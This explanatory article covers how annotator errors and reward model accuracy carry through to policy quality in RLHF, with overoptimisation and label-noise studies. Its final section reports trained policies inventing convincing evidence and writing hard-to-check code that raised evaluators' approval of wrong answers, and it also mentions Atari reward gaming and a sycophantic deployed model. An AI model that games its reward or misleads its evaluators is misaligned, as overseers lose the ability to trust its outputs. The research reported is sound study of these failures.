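# Annotator accuracy, reward model accuracy and final policy quality: how far gains at one stage carry to the next

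## The three stages and what is measured at each

Preference learning trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Preference learning is now one of several kinds of training that follow a model's first training on raw text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also lists instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of a helpful reply, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

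The method has three stages. Annotators compare pairs of answers. A reward model learns from their choices to score any answer. Developers then train the language model itself, called the policy, to write answers that score well. Each stage has its own measure: annotator accuracy, reward model accuracy and policy quality. Policy quality is the goal, but the other two are cheaper and quicker to measure, so developers rely on them, usually assuming that gains at the earlier stages will carry through to the policy.

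### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the model produces two replies. Answer A recommends six or seven minutes in boiling water, then a cold rinse. Answer B is three paragraphs long, discusses altitude and the egg's freshness, and recommends ten minutes, which gives a firm yolk. An annotator picks one. In the standard form of the method, the annotator records only this choice, not the reasons for it or how close it was.

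Annotator accuracy is the share of such labels that match the right answer, or the considered preference the label is meant to record. The egg question has a right answer, so an annotator who skims and picks B for its thoroughness has made an error. A request for a poem has no answer key, so developers usually measure agreement between annotators instead. Measuring agreement takes one extra label per comparison. Measuring accuracy takes more, because somebody has to supply an answer key or pay an expert to think for longer than the annotator did. But agreement doesn't reveal errors that annotators share, as when two annotators who both favour long answers pick B.

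The reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. To connect its numbers to the annotators' choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, it predicts a 73% chance that an annotator picks A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, so it is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over thousands of comparisons. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding five points to the score of every answer to the egg question would change neither the prediction nor the loss. *Direct Preference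 Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a shift also leaves the best policy unchanged.

Reward model accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. It is a coarser measure than the loss because it doesn't depend on the size of the gap between scores. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 count as one correct ranking, and so do scores of 0.21 and 0.20. Accuracy also doesn't measure reward variance, which is how widely the scores spread over a policy's own answers.

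Random guessing is right 50% of the time on pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses a harder test, in which the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four and random guessing is right 25% of the time. Scores from the two formats are not directly comparable. A reward model that ranked the correct answer above each of the three wrong ones 80% of the time, with independent errors, would rank it first in only about half of the sets of four. Accuracy is an attractive measure because, once the labelled test set exists, testing another reward model requires only scoring a few thousand answers, with no training. Malik and colleagues were able to evaluate more than a hundred reward models this way.

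### From a score to a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes n answers to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, and as n grows, the outcome depends increasingly on the order of the highest-scoring answers.

Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far a procedure like this has moved the model from its starting point. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its old one. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n, the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

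Policy gradient training changes the weights. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update raises the probability of those that scored above average and lowers the rest. PPO, RLOO and GRPO are versions of this that differ in how they estimate the average and how they keep each update small. Here the size of the score gaps matters as well as their order, since a larger gap gives a stronger push. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, so that the quantity the training maximises is

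r(answer) − β × log(new probability / old probability)

When β is 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the reward of an answer that training has made ten times more likely. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply.

Their own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), removes the separate reward model. The penalised problem has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). Rearranging this equation gives the reward as β times the log ratio of new to old probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That shared term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving a loss that compares the two answers' log ratios directly. A developer can therefore train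 the policy on annotators' choices in one step, without sampling new answers during training. This merges the second and third stages, but one can still measure how often the implied reward ranks held-out pairs correctly.

Policy quality is how good the trained policy's answers are, as measured by human judges, a stronger model acting as judge, or problems with known answers, rather than by the reward model used to train it. Of the three stages, this one takes the most work to measure, since comparing ten reward models requires ten training runs and a round of judging for each. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a trained policy turns out badly, the result doesn't show whether the reward model or the training that used it was at fault.

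### When the score rises and the answers get worse

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimised hard enough against it will exploit its errors. The field's picture of this comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models of the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues wanted to plot true quality against the amount of optimisation, but that would have taken far more human labels than they could afford. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

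The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, levelled off and fell. The stretch after the peak is overoptimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- policy gradient: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). Roughly, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how fast the proxy's faults offset that improvement. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there. The best-of-n formula, fitted on data up to n = 1,000, also predicted the curve up to n = 60,000.

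Larger proxies had smaller β and higher peaks. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies barely beat chance. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, and at a given KL divergence the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also suspected, on evidence they called weak, that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever combination of model size and data had produced them.

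Random error in the reward model explains part of the gap between proxy and gold scores, but not why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus an independent error, picking the answer with the highest proxy score partly selects for errors in its favour. When the gold reward and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real, so the gold score still rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. They give length as an example. Among ordinary replies about eggs, three paragraphs may well be better than one curt line, and a reward model can learn from this that longer is better. The policy then writes replies of eleven paragraphs. A held-out test made of ordinary replies contains almost no replies that long, so reward model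 accuracy can stay high while the fault goes undetected.

Methods that drop the reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for DPO and its relatives, and the policy gradient formula fits their win rates as judged by GPT-4. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best gold reward that any amount of selection could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. If it grew exactly that way, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would give about 40% more improvement. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact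 form is uncertain, but growth proportional to the data or to its square root fitted far worse. Their theory also implies that the amount of optimisation a reward model can withstand, measured in KL divergence, rises only with the logarithm of the amount of data used to train it.

In all of the gold-model experiments, the gold model's labels are correct by definition, unless the researchers add noise on purpose. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out how a real annotator's label can differ from what the annotator, or anyone else, actually wants.

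### What makes an early measurement a fair substitute

Medical researchers faced this problem well before machine learning researchers did. A trial that measures deaths can take a decade, so researchers look for something they can measure sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour shrinkage. This is called a surrogate endpoint, or surrogate metric. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a strict standard by requiring that a test of no difference between treatments on the surrogate also be a valid test of no difference on the true outcome. In practice, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and the treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate, so that the outcome is independent of treatment once the patient's history on the surrogate is known.

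No measurement is therefore a valid surrogate for every comparison. Prentice observed that blood pressure might serve for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure but would be useless for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol, though both kinds of drug aim to prevent heart disease.

Correlation falls well short of this standard. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. But in a trial that counted deaths, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to the medical digest Journal Watch. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that correlates with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

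Milder failures are common. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes twelve breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients. Patients whose tumours had vanished by the time of surgery relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. Across the trials, however, a treatment's effect on how often tumours vanished explained about 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death, so the surrogate was a poor way to compare treatments even though it predicted patients' outcomes.

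In preference learning, reward model accuracy can be treated as the surrogate and policy quality as the outcome. The treatment is any change a developer makes to the reward model, such as cleaner labels, a larger base model or a different loss. Prentice's criterion then requires that reward models of equal accuracy yield equally good policies, however they reached that accuracy. The hunch about held-out loss in Gao and colleagues has this form. The same question arises one stage earlier, with annotator accuracy as the surrogate for reward model accuracy.

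The reasons Buyse and colleagues give for surrogates failing apply here with little change. A treatment can affect the outcome without affecting the surrogate, as when a new loss function changes the spread of the scores but not their order. A common cause can also improve both. A laboratory with better data is likely to have more accurate reward models and better starting policies, so the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. People also react to the surrogate, and a team that sees poor accuracy may train more cautiously against that reward model, which hides the damage the model would otherwise have done.

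A surrogate measure can also become less predictive of the final outcome over time. Buyse and colleagues cite advanced colorectal cancer, where treatment effects on the time until the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival across ten early trials, but only 46% across 22 later trials, after more follow-up treatments had become available. A link between accuracy and policy quality found under one training method should likewise be checked again under the next.

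### Reading a correlation over a dozen reward models

Studies of this link tend to be small because every data point requires a training run. Suppose a study of 13 reward models finds a correlation of 0.4 between accuracy and policy quality. Fisher's standard approximation converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is close to normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. Converted back, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.8, which is compatible with both no relationship and a strong one. With 13 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 for the interval to exclude zero, and a correlation of 0.4 needs about 25 models.

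Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume independent data points. Reward models built on the same base model share its quirks, so their results are not independent. Reusing models also creates dependence. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine, so their 90 pairs come from only ten models.

The correlation also depends on how widely the reward models' accuracies are spread. Suppose it is 0.8 across reward models that range from near chance to excellent. Among a subset with a third of that spread, it would drop to about 0.4, even if the underlying relationship and the scatter around it stayed the same. Developers who choose among the leading reward models work in a narrow band like this; the top twenty or so that Malik and colleagues list fall between 72.5% and 84.1%. Accuracy can matter a good deal over the full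 range even if the correlation within such a band is weak. Conversely, a study can get a strong correlation by including a few deliberately ruined reward models, but that is little help in choosing between two good ones. The slope, meaning how much policy quality changes per point of accuracy, is easier to compare across studies, because narrowing the range makes the estimate noisier without shrinking it.

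## Wrong labels: what annotator errors do to the reward model and the policy

Estimates of how often annotators pick the wrong answer vary widely. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) puts the rate at 5% to 10% for people comparing video game clips less than two seconds long. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published rates of 19% to 37% for crowd workers and 15% to about 41% for language models acting as annotators. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates a rate of 39% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences between chat replies.

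The higher figures depend partly on what counts as an error. The 22% that Gao, Alon and Metzler list for AI labels on summaries is the share on which a language model disagreed with a human annotator, and the human may have been the one who was wrong. If two annotators each err independently with probability e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens (1 − e)² + e² of the time. Agreement of 75% would then mean that each errs about 15% of the time, not 25%. If they share some of their mistakes, the true error rate is higher than this.

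### Errors in the test labels

Held-out labels usually come from the same annotators as the training labels, so they contain the same kinds of mistakes. If the reward model ranks a share a of the pairs correctly, and a share e of the test labels is flipped at random, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The first term covers pairs where the reward model and the label are both right, and the second covers pairs where both are wrong and therefore match. When e is 25%, a reward model with a true accuracy of 90% has a measured accuracy of 70%, and a perfect one has a measured accuracy of 75%.

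The formula is equivalent to e + a(1 − 2e), so each point of true accuracy adds only 1 − 2e points to measured accuracy. When e is 25%, a real improvement of four points raises measured accuracy by only two, and detecting it takes at least four times as many test comparisons. The better of two reward models still scores higher on average, provided the flips are unrelated to either model's mistakes.

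### Random flips and shared mistakes

Randomly flipping training labels weakens the signal without reversing it, as long as fewer than half are flipped. If careful annotators would prefer answer A with probability p, and a share e of the labels is flipped, a label favours A with probability e + (1 − 2e)p. When e is below 50%, this is above one half exactly when p is. Suppose 90% of careful annotators would choose the six-minute egg over the ten-minute one. After 30% of the labels are flipped, 66% still favour the six-minute answer. The score gap that best fits the labels under the Bradley–Terry formula falls from 2.2 to about 0.7 but keeps its sign.

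A reward model can therefore learn the right order from badly corrupted labels, but it needs many more of them. For close comparisons, the information in each label shrinks roughly in proportion to (1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels flipped. By this estimate, 10,000 comparisons are worth about 1,600 clean ones if 30% of the labels are flipped, and about 100 if 45% are.

Mistakes that annotators share are different, because they can make the majority label wrong. Suppose the longer answer is better in four comparisons out of five, and annotators err on 5% of those. In the fifth, the shorter answer is better, but they pick the longer one 70% of the time. Their overall error rate is only 18%, yet most labels favour the longer answer in both kinds of comparison, so a reward model can learn to score length however many labels it is trained on. Its true accuracy would be 80%. On held-out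 labels from the same annotators it would measure 90%, because it reproduces most of their mistakes, while a reward model that ranked every pair correctly would measure 82%. A developer who chose by measured accuracy would therefore pick the model that scores length. Shared mistakes can come from annotators' tastes or from a policy that learns to write persuasive wrong answers.

### Reward models trained on flipped labels

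In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public preference datasets, swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a growing, randomly selected share of the comparisons. They report that performance was unaffected until the share reached 30% to 40%.

In their results, accuracy falls more than that. With 30% of labels flipped, 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept between 89% and 95% of their peak accuracy. The other two both used the plain 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which kept 85% on a safety dataset and 79% on HH-RLHF. These percentages understate the loss because guessing scores 50%. A reward model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps nine tenths of it falls to 63%, losing about a third of its advantage over guessing. If it keeps 79%, it falls to 55% and loses about three quarters of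 that advantage.

The reward models' confidence changed more visibly. As more labels were flipped, the probability they gave to the preferred answer drifted towards 50% on every dataset and at every model size. Shen and colleagues conclude that label noise mostly makes predictions less certain and seldom reverses them, which matches the arithmetic for random flips. The probabilities even became better calibrated. For one dataset, the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of the labels were flipped.

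This shrinking would matter in policy gradient training. Halving every score gap while keeping the KL penalty fixed has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty, so the policy moves less from its starting point. Best-of-n sampling would be unaffected if all the gaps shrank equally. Shen and colleagues trained no policies, so their experiment doesn't measure how much of this happens in practice.

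*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains on graded ratings of how much better one answer is, reports a similar slow decline. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered the average score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, from 84.3% to 80.4%, and replacing half lowered it to 75.7%. Systematic shifts in the ratings did much less harm, with scores between 80.8% and 84.6%. A habit that annotators share is not always damaging, since an annotator who exaggerates every preference may still pick the right answer each time.

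### Policies trained on flipped labels

Ibarz and colleagues tested how label errors affect a trained policy, in this case a program that plays Atari games. They had a simulated annotator compare clips using the game's score, then added mistakes at chosen rates. At error rates of 5% to 10%, similar to those of human annotators, the mistakes had a minor effect in most of the nine games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips contain none and few labels carry any information. That probably left fewer informative correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

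With language models, the damage from wrong labels can depend on how hard the developer optimises against the reward model. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulated pool of 13 annotators from differently prompted OpenAI models to compare pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions. They trained reward models after flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels, then applied best-of-n sampling with increasing n. With 0% and 17.5% flips, the win rate kept rising as n grew. With 25%, it rose and then fell, which is overoptimisation. This effect grew roughly in step with the flip rate. Removing the flips but keeping all 13 annotators eliminated the fall, so most of it came from the random flips rather than from differences of opinion among the annotators.

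The claim that random flips preserve the ordering assumes plentiful data, so this result does not contradict it. By the rough estimate above, 10,000 comparisons with 25% flips are worth 2,500 clean ones, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found that reward models trained on less data peak earlier and lower. The result also shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. The reward model trained on 25% flips still improved the answers for small n, and a developer who stopped at small n would have seen little wrong with it.

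Gao, Alon and Metzler measured how label noise affects policy quality. They trained a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters, used it to label answers from a 770-million-parameter policy, corrupted 5% to 50% of the labels, and trained the policy on them with DPO. The gold model then judged how often the trained policy beat its starting point. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Even at 45% noise the trained policy beat its starting point more than half the time, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, training made it worse. This steepening would be expected if the useful information in the labels falls with (1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels corrupted.

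They tested three kinds of noise: flips spread evenly over all comparisons, flips concentrated on close ones, and random error added to each answer's gold score. At equal rates, all three did about the same harm. Under each, the better answer was still more likely to be preferred on every pair, so the experiment doesn't cover mistakes shared by enough annotators to make the majority wrong. Stronger regularisation, including a stronger KL penalty, generally didn't help. Discarding comparisons between answers with similar gold scores removed over half the data but still helped, except when the flips were evenly spread. Real developers have no gold model to filter with, so they should expect a smaller benefit.

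A more recent experiment with a larger model found a substantial loss at a moderate error rate. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with SimPO, a relative of DPO. The model was scored on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the replies and a correction removes the advantage of longer ones. Before this training, it won 17.1% of comparisons against the benchmark's reference answers. Training on the original labels raised this to 32.1%, but only to 25.1% when 20% of the labels were flipped at random, so the flips removed nearly half the gain. The paper's proposed method, which gives less weight to comparisons whose ranking is easily disturbed, scored higher in both conditions, at 35.7% and 27.8%. It lost about as many points to the flips as SimPO did, so its lead under noise seems to come more from its advantage on the original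 labels than from greater resistance to wrong ones.

Test accuracy can also hold steady or even rise when labels are damaged. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), extra labels record which of two preferences is stronger. Flipping half of these labels, which makes them meaningless, slightly raised the test accuracy of one version of the method but lowered its policy's win rate.

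### Errors that follow a pattern

Most of these experiments use random flips because they are easy to produce and control, but Ibarz and colleagues also trained Atari agents on labels from real people. These agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong than agents trained on the simulated annotator's labels. In Montezuma's Revenge, random mistakes explain part of the difference. In Breakout and Pong, the people favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agents could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also marked down clips in which the character died, though the game's score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. There was only one training run with human labels for each game and schedule, but the failures closely match the annotators' habits.

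Two studies have simulated patterned labelling errors in text data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flipped label depend on features of the answers, including length, and found that the accuracy and win rates of DPO and SimPO dropped quickly as flips increased. Cho and colleagues compared random flips with flips chosen by length, which taught the model to prefer shorter answers. One DPO variant designed to withstand wrong labels did worse than ordinary DPO once the length-based flips reached 20%. A method that copes with random errors can therefore fail on patterned ones, and most such methods are tested on random errors.

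Datasets that record who gave each label allow another approach. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates each annotator's reliability while the policy trains, alternating between two steps. It first computes the probability that each label is correct, using the annotator's current reliability and the policy's ranking of the two answers. It then retrains the policy with those probabilities as weights and resets each annotator's reliability to the average probability across their labels. If an annotator is 90% reliable but the policy gives the labelled answer only a 5% chance of being better, the estimated chance that the label is correct falls to about 32%, and training then pushes the policy mainly towards the other answer.

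On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human annotators, this raised the length-corrected win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 36.7% to 41.1%, and that of Mistral from 28.8% to 31.8%. Much of the benefit may come from softening doubtful labels, whoever gave them, rather than from spotting careless annotators. Cao and colleagues got an even larger gain for Mistral, from 28.5% to 35.5%, on a dataset that doesn't identify annotators, where they treated all labels as coming from one person. The method also rates annotators partly by whether they agree with the policy, so if most annotators and the policy are wrong in the same way, it will discount the minority who are right.

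### Replacing people with a language model

Replacing the annotator is a more realistic test than flipping labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 Large label the same comparisons people had labelled. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, then trained a policy with each reward model, using PaLM 2's smallest version throughout. Human judges compared the resulting policies.

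| Task | AI labels matching human labels | Reward model accuracy: human / AI labels | Policy result: human / AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 79.3% / 74.2% | 73% / 71% wins |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 76.0% / 67.8% | 64% / 63% wins |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 72.1% / 69.7% | 76% / 88% harmless |

Wins are measured against the starting policy, whose harmless rate was 64%. On all three tasks, the reward model trained on AI labels was less accurate than the one trained on human labels, by as much as eight points. Yet its policies did as well as those trained on human labels on the first two tasks and better on the third. This may be partly because the accuracy test used held-out human labels from the same datasets, so a reward model trained on human labels scores higher for copying those annotators' habits, as in the length example above. AI labels also cost less, at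 an estimated 6 cents per comparison against 67 cents for human labels.

The AI labeller's 78% agreement on summaries is higher than the 73% to 77% that earlier researchers had estimated for people on the same dataset. But the comparison is skewed in the AI labeller's favour, because Lee and colleagues measured its agreement only on summaries where the human annotator had expressed high confidence.

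They also varied the quality of the AI labels. A more detailed prompt that asked for reasoning raised agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, and judges preferred the resulting policy to the one from the simpler prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. Yet the preferred policy's reward model was less accurate than the other's, at 74.2% against 77.9%. When the smallest PaLM 2 did the labelling, agreement fell to 62.7%, but the policy still beat its starting point 68% of the time, against 71% with the large labeller, a difference that was not statistically significant. A two-point difference in agreement therefore seemed to affect the policy much more than a fifteen-point one. Variation between rounds of judging could account for some of this, since policies trained with the detailed prompt won 67% against the starting policy in one comparison and 71% in another. Lee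 and colleagues say that firm conclusions would need more than two policies.

The same small labeller produced a better policy when it scored the policy's answers directly, without a reward model. That policy won 74% of comparisons with the starting point, and judges preferred it to the policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time. Using a reward model apparently lost some of what the labeller could contribute. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model copies the labeller imperfectly and goes out of date as the policy's answers change.

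Dubois and colleagues found a clearer advantage for human labels. They trained policies with PPO and asked crowd workers to compare the policies' outputs with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The policy trained on crowd workers' labels won 55% of the time, the one trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%, and the one trained on the simulated pool's labels, with 25% of them flipped, won 43%. The starting policy had won 44%, so training on the noisiest labels did not improve the win rate.

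GPT-4 was a more consistent annotator than the crowd workers. A single GPT-4 label differed from the majority of its other labels about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. That consistency evidently wasn't enough to produce the better policy. The judges were also crowd workers and may have shared the annotators' tastes, such as choosing the longer answer 62% of the time. The KL penalty in training was also ten times stronger for the human labels than for the noisy simulated ones, so label quality may not explain the whole gap.

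These experiments do not test the choice that a developer with a labelling budget faces, between many labels from crowd workers and fewer from experts. Flipping labels at random imitates carelessness, but experts mostly offer protection against mistakes that annotators share, such as choosing a wrong answer because it is thorough. To find out whether that protection improves the policy, researchers would need to have experts and crowd workers label the same comparisons, train several policies on each set of labels, and use judges with the time and knowledge to check the answers. If the judges were ordinary crowd workers, the experiment would favour policies that had learned the crowd's mistakes.

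## Annotators whose accuracy falls as the policy is trained

Annotators' error rates depend on the answers they are judging. Developers usually measure annotator accuracy on answers from before training, and training then replaces those answers with ones that score well. If some of the new answers score well because their mistakes are hard to spot, annotators will make more errors even though their skill and effort haven't changed. Experiments that simulate annotator error by flipping 25% of the labels leave out this effect, because the error rate stays at 25% however the policy changes.

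### An experiment with convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024; not the team behind *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*) ran the best-known test of whether annotators become less accurate as the policy is trained, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained policies with PPO on two tasks with known right answers, then had people judge answers from before and after training.

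In the first task, the policy gets a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then picks an answer and writes an argument for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the second task, the policy writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests. Each problem has 34 tests on average. The starting policies were fine-tuned versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for questions and DeepSeek-Coder for programs.

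For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule to imitate a hurried evaluator. Evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. These rewards correlated with human judgements at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's judgements and 0.49 between true correctness and human judgements.

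The final judges were 35 freelancers for the questions and 10 engineering and computer science students for the programs. The freelancers could read the passage but had only three minutes to decide. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew which policy had written an answer.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
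|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reproduces the result, reports a fall of 1.8 points with the general reward model. The last column covers only questions that both the starting policy and the trained one got wrong.

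Some simple algebra connects these columns. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that evaluators approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

- approval = ct + (1 − c)f
- annotator accuracy = ct + (1 − c)(1 − f)

If only f rises, approval goes up and accuracy goes down by the same amount. The programming results fit this almost exactly, with approval up 14.3 points and errors up 14.4, so nearly all the extra approvals probably went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, errors rose much more than approval. If correctness hardly changed, evaluators must also have rejected more correct answers. Their accuracy fell from 57% to 42%, which is below chance partly because the scoring treated "unsure" as a rejection.

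Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors on the trained policy's answers, so the extra errors don't seem to come from a few gullible people. They don't seem to come from less effort either, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The written answers suggest how training produced the errors. Both the starting and trained policies invented evidence, but the starting policy's was sometimes irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained policy's arguments were more consistent and its fake statistics more believable. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students relied on tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8%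 of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting policy's version.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose far less than in the main experiment. This suggests that the problem lay in what the other reward signals failed to detect, rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

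### What critics found in the code

Wen and colleagues present their training as a standard RLHF pipeline that produced misleading answers without anyone intending it. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) disputes this. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment, their trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting policy in the published code already chose B 88.5% of the time.

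Chandna and colleagues then found that the code cut the passages to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage while the policy was training, and the task-specific one hadn't been given it when learning from human judgements either. A policy has little way to improve except by sounding more convincing if it usually can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check the answers it gives.

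The programming task had a milder version of the problem. A 384-token limit cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The same limit applied to the programs, which may have favoured dense code that is harder for people to check. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

They reran only one of the three set-ups, the questions with the general reward model. Using roughly the original code, they reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose and correctness fell slightly. They then made three changes:

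- The policy and the reward model both saw the whole passage.
- Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts, replaced Llama 2.
- New prompts had the policy reason before choosing an answer and told the reward model to look for verified quotations.

With all three changes, correctness rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they brought back the shortened passages and again withheld the passage from the reward model, but kept the other two changes, correctness stayed close to chance but no longer fell. They didn't test whether the new model or the new prompts had stopped the decline.

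Chandna and colleagues conclude from this last run that reward hacking had already disappeared, defining it as reward rising while correctness falls. This is a narrow test of the original claim, because Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while correctness did not change. In this run too, the reward rose while correctness stayed near chance. Only human evaluators could show whether the arguments had become more persuasive, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study.

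They describe their experimental evidence as partial, but consider the bugs serious enough on their own to threaten the paper's conclusions, and they think the reported effects are probably much too large. They agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in deployed products trained on users' feedback, of which OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025 is the best-known example. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the incentive is when the feedback comes from annotators.

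The researchers replied that they had built in the reward models' flaws deliberately, withholding the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, as in earlier research on supervising AI systems through debate. They added that popular training software often cuts off long texts, that many companies can't afford to train on them, and that they had not asked for deception in their prompts, training examples or rewards. The critics answer that judges in one of the earlier debate studies had aids such as a tool for verifying quotations.

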